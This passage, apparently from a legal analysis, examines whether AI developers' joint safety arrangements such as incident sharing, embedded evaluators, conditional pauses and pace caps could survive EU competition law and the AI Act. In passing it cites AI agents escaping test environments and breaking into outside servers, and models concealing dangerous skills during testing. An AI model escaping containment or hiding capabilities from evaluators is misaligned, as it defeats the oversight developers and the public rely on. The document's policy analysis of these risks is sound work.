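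On that reading, a developer's duty to manage risks during testing could, oddly, depend on whether it later releases the model. Suppose a model escapes during a test in July. If the developer releases it in October, it must have managed the risks over the summer, but if it cancels the release, it may never have owed a duty for that model, even though the danger in July was the same.

The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an unnamed official who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen gave a broader reading in a Reuters interview, saying that the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models, according to Cointelegraph's *La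 responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. Even the official's narrower reading is too broad for some lawyers, who dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

The official's view is sensible as policy but hard to derive from the Act's text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and an agent that breaks into someone else's server has not been supplied that way. The Act might also apply because, as Hardwareluxx mentions, its research exclusion does not cover tests under real-world conditions. But that phrase suggests a test the company meant to run in the real world, not one that got out by accident.

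The companies' own conduct also weakens the claim that the Act does not cover such incidents. When asked, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported the incidents under the Act. They may have done so out of caution, since a company can report an incident without conceding that the law required it.

Until a court decides, an agreement on internal models has a better chance of meeting the first exception than one on released models. But a developer that tells the AI Office it has always managed the risks of its internal models under Article 55 would struggle to convince the Commission's competition department that no law covers them. If the courts adopt the broad reading, the Act would already cover internal models, and an agreement on them may no longer be indispensable.

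### Pace, and models sold elsewhere

The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations triggers duties, but nothing in the Act limits how much computation a developer may use, how often it may release a model or how quickly its models may improve. Before the Act became law, Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that regulators can respond to fast technology by speeding up oversight or by slowing down the technology. The EU has mostly tried to speed up oversight. When journalists asked Regnier in September 2026 about slowing AI development for safety, he said that the EU welcomed AI services that complied with its law, and that compliance was the companies' responsibility (Ekonomist). He was not aware that Anthropic had contacted the Commission about its proposal.

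The Guidelines allow firms to agree on a standard above the legal minimum, although a legislator that sets a minimum has also chosen not to set a higher one. So even if the legislator chose to leave the pace of development free, an authority would go too far in concluding that there is no gap for an agreement to fill. But the developers would have to identify a danger that remains when each of them obeys Article 55.

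Cumulative risk may be a gap in the AI Act that an agreement could fill. Suppose the industry releases ten models a year, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which its developer considers acceptable. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is about 9.6 per cent. Each developer assesses only its own models, so nobody is responsible for the total. Capping releases at five would reduce it to 4.9 per cent, but so would halving the acceptable risk per model to 0.5 per cent, without cancelling any releases. The gap is real, but it justifies stricter safeguards at least as well as a cap on releases, unless nobody knows how to make the models safer.

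The Act also does not cover models that a company sells only outside the EU, though it binds companies based anywhere for the models they place on the EU market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which analyses 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, notes that some models were released late in the EU and others were not released there at all. A worldwide agreement could cover models that are not sold in the EU. The developers would have to explain how covering them protects their European customers, which is easier for a model that could attack computers anywhere than for one that gives bad medical advice to users in the United States.

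American state law fills part of both gaps. The Guidelines refer only to EU and national law, so a state statute does not trigger their rule, but it does affect what developers would do without an agreement. Pistillo points out that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. It therefore expressly covers what the AI Act leaves in doubt, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to have a safety policy and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. But both laws largely let each company decide which safeguards its policy contains, so neither creates a common threshold.

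### Can developers work out compliance together?

The Guidelines assume that firms comply with the law individually. A post on the European Law Blog in October 2026 argues that the EU increasingly makes compliance collective. Companies usually know more than regulators about their technology and the cost of controlling it, so EU legislators rely on industry to help turn broad duties into practical methods, for example through codes of practice under Article 56. But when rivals pool this knowledge, they may also remove the uncertainty about one another's plans that competition law is meant to protect.

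The danger is greater with AI than the technical vocabulary suggests, because safety information can reveal commercial plans. A risk assessment can show where a company sees its weaknesses and intends to invest, and a schedule for outside evaluation can show when a model will come out. If one developer tells a rival that evaluators will have its next model for the first three weeks of March, the rival can guess that it need not hurry a release in February.

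In *Banco BPN* (C-298/22), Portuguese banks had exchanged information on their lending, and national consumer law required them to disclose some of it. According to the European Law Blog, the Court of Justice said that an exchange required by law does not infringe Article 101 insofar as it affects the market no more than complying with the law already does. The national court still ruled against the banks, rejecting their argument that they had merely repeated what the law made them disclose.

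This would give AI developers limited protection. Rivals can already read the summary of safety measures that a developer has to publish, so sending them a copy should make no difference. The same reasoning doesn't cover the full incident report that the developer must send to the AI Office, because the Act does not require it to inform competitors. To be safe, developers could share the technical cause of an escape and how it was fixed, but leave out the model's capabilities and release date.

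The blog's argument helps with the second exception, since a law that provides for companies to help write a code evidently leaves some room for cooperation, which developers could use to compare test methods or design a shared evaluation. But helping to write a code is different from complying jointly, because each developer still owes the Article 55 duties for its own models. Article 56 also does not provide for rivals to coordinate the timing of training or releases.

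### Applying the rule to the four model agreements

| Agreement | Duty already imposed | Gap left | Room for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office | Rivals do not receive the reports, and most near misses go unreported | Considerable, for technical causes and repairs |
| Common test standard | Developers evaluate models and reduce risks; Code signatories also use outside evaluators | There is no common level of safety, and the cover for internal models is uncertain | Considerable, for a substantially higher minimum or cheaper shared tests |
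| Conditional pause | Code signatories do not proceed if the risk exceeds their own limit | Each signatory chooses its own limit and judges whether it has reached it | Some, for a stricter common threshold and outside verification |
| Pace cap | None | Many acceptable risks can add up to a large one | Very little, unless stricter safeguards are impossible |

The pace cap is the hardest to justify, even though it repeats no existing duty. An agreement can fail because the law already requires what it would add, but developers who find a gap in the law must still prove that they need a restriction to fill it. Much of the common test standard would repeat the Act, so the developers would have to show which tests or safeguards went substantially further, and an authority would ignore the rest.

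The Commission's expectations under the AI Act may also change. According to Arab48, it is advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long evaluation should take. If developers agreed on a minimum of six weeks and the Commission later treated six weeks as necessary for complying with Article 55, their clause would no longer add anything to what the Act requires.

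## Would a less restrictive arrangement achieve the same?

Where the AI Act leaves a gap, developers would still have to show that nothing milder than their agreement could fill it. Whether a milder arrangement would work depends on what stops each developer from taking the precaution alone. There are three possible obstacles:

- **Ignorance:** the developer does not know about a danger, or does not know how to prevent it.
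- **Distrust:** it would take the precaution if it could be sure that its rivals were taking it too.
- **Incentive to defect:** it would gain by skipping the precaution even if it were sure that its rivals were taking it.

Two developers may fail to act carefully because they distrust each other, as in an assurance game, or because each has an incentive to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A contract with penalties can overcome either problem, but a milder arrangement is usually enough to overcome distrust. The table lists the arrangements from mildest to strictest.

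| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Ignorance | Distrust and the incentive to defect |
| Embedded evaluators | Most of the distrust | The incentive to defect, unless exposure is costly |
| Conditional pledges | Distrust, if outsiders can check them | The incentive to defect, since a developer can withdraw its pledge |
| Common test standard | The incentive to test less than the minimum | The incentive to hurry in everything else |
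| Conditional pause | The incentive to race past a dangerous threshold | Ignorance of how to make the model safe |
| Pace cap | The incentive to go faster than the cap | Ignorance, and carelessness within the cap |

### Information exchange

The mildest arrangement, sharing safety information, already exists. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined it. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Developers who wanted a stricter agreement would have to explain why sharing information is not enough.

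Sharing information may well be enough for some dangers. OpenAI's September incident began with a misconfigured network control. A rival that learned the technical cause could check its own network within days, and would want to, because an escaped agent could damage its systems. Sharing information achieves much less when a developer already knows what it should do. If one company reports that it found a dangerous capability only after two months of testing, its rivals learn that short tests are unreliable, but they still have a commercial reason to keep theirs short.

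The content of the exchange also matters. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think this model suits reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but not discussions of capabilities, release dates or investment in training. The Forum's inclusion of capabilities is therefore its riskiest feature. A company that warns its rivals that its new model can find unknown software flaws also reveals how far it has progressed.

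### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators mainly address distrust between rivals. A pre-release test shows what a model can do at one moment, whereas evaluators with continuing access could see whether a company had shortened a test, switched off its monitoring or quietly resumed training. Rivals would know this too if the evaluators published their findings.

The risk of exposure also weakens a developer's incentive to break a promise, provided somebody punishes it for what the evaluators find. Suppose it would gain 10 by breaking the promise and lose 15 in customers, staff and lawsuits if anyone found out. It does better to keep the promise if the chance of discovery exceeds two in three, which on-site evaluators could plausibly ensure. But if customers do not care about the precaution and the developer would lose only 5, it gains by breaking the promise even if discovery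 is certain. Customers are more likely to be indifferent to safeguards against biological weapons, because those safeguards mostly protect other people, so evaluators may have little effect on the precautions where the public has the most at stake.

The evaluators could also create a competition problem. A team that worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic would know both companies' release dates. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels of chemical producers, although it sold no chemicals itself. A separate team for each developer would largely avoid this risk. So would a rule that evaluators tell outsiders only whether the developer has kept its commitments.

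### Pledges that depend on a rival's pledge

In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman responded that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. In November, with no contract between the two companies, OpenAI began admitting outside assessors. An authority could reasonably conclude that neither company needs an agreement to let evaluators in, though it should first check whether OpenAI's assessors see as much as Anthropic's.

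This was an easy case because giving evaluators access does not stop a company from training models, and because Anthropic had attached no condition. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to pause when the other did, both could have kept training indefinitely without breaking their promises. To end that deadlock, one company has to go first or the pledges have to name a date. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop training on 1 March if OpenAI had promised by 1 February to stop on the same day. That might work, but it would effectively be a contract.

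Milder measures can also work in combination. Suppose two developers each pledge to pause for six months as long as the other does. A developer that secretly restarts at once gains six months if nobody notices, but only about a week if embedded evaluators report the restart within a week and the other developer restarts too. A week's lead would hardly be worth the scandal. With evaluators in both companies, the developers would need a binding contract mainly if a week could decide the race. Those who want such a contract should have to explain why this combination would fail, and so far none of them has tried the combination for a pause.

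### When public promises become coordination

Conditional pledges may themselves be illegal, because Article 101 covers concerted practices as well as agreements. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in March the acting head of the European Commission's competition department emphasised that the Commission can pursue cases about pricing algorithms without showing a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough.

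Companies can also coordinate in public, as the Commission's *Container Shipping* case (2016) illustrates. Fourteen shipping lines had regularly announced price increases on their websites and in the press, usually three to five weeks ahead. The announcements gave the amount of the increase, the route and the date, but not the full price, and they might not bind the carrier, so they were of little use to customers. The Commission feared that the carriers were using them to test whether the others would follow, since a carrier could withdraw its increase before losing business if none did.

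The carriers offered commitments, which the Commission made binding for three years. The carriers would stop announcing price increases without stating the resulting price. They would publish future prices no more than 31 days before they took effect, and those prices would include the main charges and be binding as maximums. The Commission did not establish an infringement, so the case is evidence of its concerns rather than a ruling on what the law forbids.

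AI developers can still learn from the remedy, which let the carriers keep speaking publicly as long as they committed themselves to something their customers could use. A developer that announces "independent evaluators have access to our systems from today" likewise gives customers and the public useful information, and it cannot easily withdraw that commitment if rivals fail to respond. A tentative announcement addressed to rivals is riskier. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, Altman wrote in November that he hoped "we can agree as a field to common limits". One such post is a policy proposal, but if Anthropic answered with a threshold, Google suggested a higher one and OpenAI then adjusted its own, an authority could reasonably treat the exchange as a negotiation.

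A more precise pledge therefore gives rivals more assurance, but it is legally riskier because it looks more like an agreement. If coordinated pledges to pause would infringe Article 101(1), an authority could not sensibly call a contract dispensable on the ground that the developers should have exchanged pledges instead. It could do so where the pledges are to admit evaluators, because these hardly restrict competition.

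### A common test standard in the soft safe harbour

A common test standard might not need to meet the indispensability condition at all. The European Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to restrict competition appreciably if it meets six conditions, known as the soft safe harbour:

1. The procedure for developing the standard is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not settle it among themselves and present Mistral with the result.
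2. Firms that do not want to participate are under no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. Participants may be bound to follow the standard, but they remain free to apply a higher one.
4. They exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what is objectively necessary and proportionate. Test methods might qualify, but release dates would not.
5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including firms that adopt the standard later.
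6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants together have no more than 20 per cent of any affected market.

The leading developers' combined market share would almost certainly exceed 20 per cent. Applying the standard to only one model each would not bring them below that threshold, because the European Commission counts all of a firm's sales in the market. They would therefore have to show that the standard has little effect on price and quality. Testing that costs EUR 20 million would take 1 per cent of the revenue from a model that earns EUR 2 billion, but 20 per cent for a small developer whose model earns EUR 100 million. A shared laboratory could reduce the difference. It is less clear whether making customers wait three extra weeks for a model would count as a significant loss of quality, because the Commission does not discuss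 delay.

High market coverage does not necessarily make an agreement unlawful. In one of the European Commission's examples, breakfast-cereal makers covering the whole market agree to limit excess packaging, and retail prices fall slightly or stay the same. That agreement fits the safe harbour. In another, clothing sellers with 85 per cent of sales agree to require their suppliers to pay minimum wages, and the estimated effect on prices ranges from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 0.8 per cent. The Commission considers this agreement unlikely to have an appreciable effect on competition, without relying on the safe harbour. Failing one of the safe harbour's six conditions only means that an authority has to examine the agreement individually.

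Developers would also have to argue that AI safety is a sustainability objective. The European Commission's list of such objectives is open-ended and includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, so developers could reasonably argue that it covers protecting hospitals and power grids from rogue agents. If that argument failed, they would have to rely on the Commission's general rules for technical standards, which contain similar requirements on openness and access.

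### Why a standard must not limit output or become a ceiling

The safe harbour does not cover agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned. A standard sets requirements for a product, and any firm that meets them can sell as much as customers want. A limit on output makes the product scarcer regardless of its quality, which can raise prices without improving anything. The distinction is not always clear, because the European Commission allows a standard to phase out unsustainable products. A rule against releasing models without tested safeguards could qualify as a phase-out of unsafe models, but a rule against releasing more than one model a year could not.

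The freedom to exceed the agreed standard matters just as much. Suppose three developers would test for two, four and eight weeks, an average of 4.7 weeks. A minimum of four weeks raises the average to 5.3, because only the least careful developer has to test longer. If all three must test for exactly four weeks, the average falls to four because the most careful developer halves its testing, and no developer can win customers by being safer than the others.

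In *Car Emissions* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, how far a car could drive between refills and its average AdBlue consumption. They also exchanged sensitive information on these points. Each then knew that the others would not use the system to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object and fined Volkswagen and BMW EUR 875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

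The carmakers' case was the first in which the Commission found a cartel based only on limits to technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. But the Commission did not object to some of their cooperation, and told them they could standardise the filler neck of the tank, discuss the quality of the liquid and jointly develop dosing software.

For AI developers, the equivalent of a common filler neck might be a shared format for incident reports or a joint set of biological tests. The equivalent of the illegal part would be a clause barring anyone from testing for longer than four weeks, or a meeting at which each developer reveals how far it intends to exceed the EU's Code of Practice. Such a meeting could be illegal even without an agreed ceiling, because it would remove each company's uncertainty about how careful the others plan to be.

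The carmakers in *Car Emissions* held back an environmental improvement, whereas a pace cap would hold back capability for the sake of safety. This difference gives developers an argument under Article 101(3) that the carmakers could hardly have made. It does not help them much under Article 101(1), because capability is one of the main things they compete on.

### What a conditional pause would add

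OpenAI has come close to proposing a conditional pause. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* dates the idea to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. He suggested that developers commit not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a specified milestone.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and wants developers to use it alongside other evaluations. It has also started publishing its own progress on this measure, although it considers the figures competitively sensitive.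 Rivals can use them to compare thresholds, but also to see how close they are to OpenAI, and in some race models knowing this makes everyone less careful.

A perplexity threshold would be hard to justify as the least restrictive option. It measures general ability, so it would stop a model that is excellent at chemistry homework but poses no hacking risk. A threshold based on hacking tasks would restrict fewer models. Developers might reply that a model can conceal a dangerous skill in a test, or acquire one later in training, and that general ability gives an earlier warning. They would have to show that the hacking tests miss such dangers.

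A joint pause is easiest to justify when several developers are close to the same dangerous capability and none has a working safeguard. If one developer is a year ahead, it can probably pause alone without losing its lead. If a safeguard exists, a standard requiring its use achieves the same protection with less delay.

Developers can also design a pause to reduce its legal risk. An agreement that mainly pursues a sustainability objective may avoid being classified as a restriction by object if that objective casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is inherently harmful. The European Commission takes a monitoring system into account when it decides what an agreement's main object is. A pause with independent verification is therefore legally safer than one that developers police themselves, although verification would not protect an agreement that merely disguises a limit on output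 or innovation.

When discussing whether an agreement eliminates competition, the Commission also accepts that rivals may temporarily limit production of an unsustainable version of a product while they introduce a substitute. This supports a short pause while developers prepare a safer model more than it supports an open-ended pause.

### What only a pace cap could do

A pace cap is easier to enforce than a conditional pause, because anyone can count releases, but it takes an expert with access to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards work. If nobody could measure danger reliably, a crude limit like a pace cap might be the only kind that developers could verify. But embedded evaluators weaken this argument, because they would give outsiders the access that a conditional pause requires.

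The other argument for a cap is that even safe models might improve too fast for people to stay in charge. OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if the system is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. This would limit capability rather than pace, but like a limit on pace, it would hold back models in which nobody has found a fault. A test standard could not do that, so the developers would at least be right that no milder agreement delivers the same benefit. It is a separate question whether companies may choose that benefit on behalf of their customers. OpenAI itself calls it a question that "society must answer", so it seems better suited to a legislature than to three or four competitors.

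### What the American dispute reveals about need

The American dispute over a waiver is useful evidence, but the participants do not all mean the same thing by it. Amodei asked for what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, whereas Law360 reports that AI companies are approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Someone could reasonably oppose both, on the grounds that the safety conversations are already legal and that a coordinated slowdown should not be made legal.

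Lehane remarked that the companies could already talk about safety, and *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation before it starts giving the public confidence. A European authority could use this against developers who claimed that only a contract would help. But Altman was talking only about how OpenAI could start, and OpenAI has since said that shared standards are essential to keep careful companies from falling behind.

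The officials disagreed more in tone than in substance:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He suspected them of seeking protection from new competitors. The Indian Express notes that this was his personal opinion and that he did not name Anthropic.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the existing rules could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq. The department was also considering new guidance.
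- Jonathan Kanter, who led the division before him, argued that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". In his view, genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

Only Kanter addressed necessity directly. His argument is persuasive for faults that customers notice, but weaker for dangers to people who are not customers, or from a model that escapes before it goes on sale. Ferguson was suspicious of the companies' motives, but that does not show whether a less restrictive arrangement would work.

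In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of independent antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal exemption as unnecessary, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the big developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to keep their models safe. This argument suggests that voluntary restraint is insufficient, but it doesn't justify letting the companies write the rules.

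In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, also writes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but even they propose a way to structure safety talks rather than forbid them.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July that would create a more modest exception, for AI developers that share information about threats. The bill would protect only the mildest arrangement, which most of the critics consider legal anyway. The added certainty would still have some value because, as Mondaq points out, private plaintiffs may sue over cooperation that the agencies would tolerate. Companies' lawyers can therefore worry about a milder measure even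 if it is lawful. By early December, neither an exemption nor new antitrust guidance on safety talks appeared to be in place. The Justice Department issued guidance on AI on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

### The consumers' lawsuit

The four consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies coordinated largely in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders welcomed it. They argue that subscribers will get less for their money if models improve more slowly.

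According to The Indian Express, the plaintiffs accept that a company may decide for itself to slow down, but argue that rivals may not take the "shortcut" of collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not oppose the companies' asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. They therefore regard independent action and regulation as sufficient alternatives, but this is a legal position, not evidence that these alternatives would suffice. They also cite the employees' July letter, which describes competitive pressure against slowing down alone and so could help the companies show why independent action is not enough.

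The case has not tested either claim. In late October the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the joint proceedings and go to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). But the case shows that public pledges carry legal risk in both the United States and Europe.

European developers should not rely too heavily on American answers. One of the Chamber's specialists doubts that American law allows a court to weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 judgment against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to dangerous buildings. Article 101(3), by contrast, expressly provides for weighing benefits against harms, as long as the restriction is indispensable. An American who says no exemption is needed may mean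 only that harmless cooperation is legal, which does not answer whether a harmful restriction could be necessary.

### An order from a public authority

A binding order could remove the incentive to defect without any agreement between rivals. It would also apply to developers that refuse to cooperate, and each company could obey it without learning anything about the others' plans. The European Commission describes public policy as the primary remedy for externalities and cooperation between firms as secondary.

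Government encouragement is not enough to protect the firms. Under the Horizontal Guidelines, an agreement remains subject to Article 101 even if public authorities know about it, take part in the process or make it easier, but the parties escape liability if the authorities compelled them to conclude it. So neither the government mediation that Amodei suggested nor an American waiver would protect developers in Europe. In *Wood Pulp*, the American producers pointed to a statute that exempted export cartels from American antitrust law. The Court of Justice replied that the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both legal systems.

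The White House accord of 29 September offers no such protection either. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable. External auditors might reduce distrust, much as embedded evaluators would, but a company that would gain from carelessness still has an incentive to be careless.

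Even a legal requirement can be an unreliable basis for a limit. In *CIF* (2003), a case about an Italian consortium of match manufacturers, the Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must disregard a national law that requires firms to infringe EU competition rules. The authority cannot penalise firms for what the law required them to do in the past, but it can penalise them if they continue after its decision becomes final. A limit set by EU legislation would be safer than one set by a single member state.

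A court might also act where legislators have not. On 12 November four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the non-profits won, each company would have to stop whether or not its rivals agreed. A settlement in which the companies jointly agreed to slow down would be different, because they would have chosen it themselves.

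A treaty would give developers another way to agree on limits. The European Commission considers that Article 101 does not apply to agreements that aim solely to ensure compliance with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty, where a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced them. If a binding treaty set a precise limit on autonomous AI research and a signatory failed to enforce it, developers could agree to respect it anyway. No such limit exists yet, so developers could not rely on this rule in 2026.

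Whether a possible future law counts as a less restrictive alternative is debatable. Developers cannot pass a law themselves, and the indispensability test concerns realistic means of achieving the benefit. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so developers could plausibly argue that an American statute is not realistic for now. The EU is more willing to regulate but has not proposed a limit on the pace of development. An authority that told developers to wait for a hypothetical statute would be asking too much, especially if the danger were likely to arrive first. But it could reasonably require their agreement to end as soon as a law imposes the same safeguards.

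## Would a joint commitment work if some developers stayed outside?

A restriction is not indispensable if it fails to bring the benefit, even if nothing milder could replace it. If several developers pause and a company outside the agreement soon releases an equally dangerous model, the members' customers will have gained very little from waiting. The number of developers who need to sign depends on the danger, and their restraint remains useful for longer if the developers outside are further behind.

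### Two washing-machine makers out of ten

The European Commission imagines that two of ten washing-machine producers agree to abandon their more polluting models. Buyers who think only of themselves can switch to the other eight producers, so pollution hardly falls. The Commission concludes that an agreement will often need to bind a significant share of the relevant suppliers to benefit society as a whole. It gives this example when discussing whether consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, but the reasoning also bears on indispensability, because a restriction that hardly reduces pollution cannot be necessary for cleaner air.

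Market share is a poor measure of how well a joint commitment covers the risk of an AI catastrophe. It is a sensible measure for washing machines, which pollute roughly in proportion to how many people use them, but an AI developer with 1 per cent of the customers might build the model that causes a catastrophe. A commitment by two developers out of ten, on the other hand, would be enough if nobody else could build such a model.

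An agreement that only some developers sign still reduces the risk of accidents, though by less than one that all of them sign. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and an agreement halves that chance for those who sign. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6 per cent without an agreement, 8.6 per cent if two developers sign and 5.8 per cent if eight do.

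Misuse is different, because a criminal needs only one suitable model. The danger is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that the developer cannot recall the copies. If nine developers protect their models and the tenth publishes an equally capable one, the agreement delays misuse only until that release.

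### Who would have to sign

An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave out at least one close competitor. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, the best models from Google and Anthropic scored 156 to 157, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The margins of error overlap and all these companies have since released newer models, but a pause without Meta would have been fragile.

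Amodei's plan leaves it to governments to deal with Chinese developers, but governments have not agreed on any limits on what developers may train or release. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted the November talks to include good practice in testing advanced models. After the leaders met, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this. Without limits on training or release, developers have to assume for now that their Chinese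 rivals would carry on.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also calculates that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In an analysis published in July, AISI measured the gap for hacking alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind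 on Epoch AI's own hacking index in October. The tests differ, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.

AISI cautions that its figures do not cover biology or other skills, and that they probably underestimate open models slightly because it did not tune its methods to those models. It also does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

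Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable the outsiders' models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the outsiders are now. To judge a pause, an authority would need to know how long the outsiders will take to reach the point where the leaders stopped. The two periods differ if the leaders have recently jumped ahead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in July that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the leaders by the first measure, but expected Moonshot and Z.ai to need nearly nine months from April to match Mythos Preview, with a range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

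By Epoch AI's own numbers, too, outsiders would probably need more than four months to catch up with developers that paused. The four-month lag it reports corresponds to eight points on the index, and it finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year. An outsider improving at that speed would need about seven months to gain eight points, although outsiders may not keep to their past speed.

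### What a pause would gain

Suppose the members stop improving their models while outsiders continue at their usual speed. If the outsiders need four months to catch up, then for those four months no model surpasses the best one that existed when the pause began, and safety researchers can use the time. After that, the outsiders develop more capable models. The table shows how many months this delay lasts and the members' position when they resume.

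| Length of pause | Outsiders need 4 months | Outsiders need 7 months | Outsiders need 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 gained; members 1 month ahead | 3 gained; 4 ahead | 3 gained; 6 ahead |
| 6 months | 4 gained; members 2 months behind | 6 gained; 1 ahead | 6 gained; 3 ahead |
| 12 months | 4 gained; members 8 months behind | 7 gained; 5 behind | 9 gained; 3 behind |

The gain from a pause cannot exceed the time outsiders need to catch up. If they need four months, all of a three-month pause contributes to the benefit, but only the first four months of a six-month or 12-month pause do. An authority could accept those four months and reject the rest.

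Slowing down instead of stopping would not lengthen the delay. If the members continue at half speed, an outsider four months behind catches up in eight months. The members make four months' progress in that time, so the frontier is again four months later than it would have been. On these assumptions, an agreement that left out the Chinese developers could not provide the extra year or two of research that Amodei hopes for.

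The extra months can have some value, because models that the members have not built cannot cause accidents. But the most capable models would then belong to developers that had refused to sign and might be less careful. The Commission also requires larger benefits the longer consumers have to wait for them. A pause would disadvantage customers from the first day, but they would get the safer models only at the end.

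### If outsiders depend on the leaders

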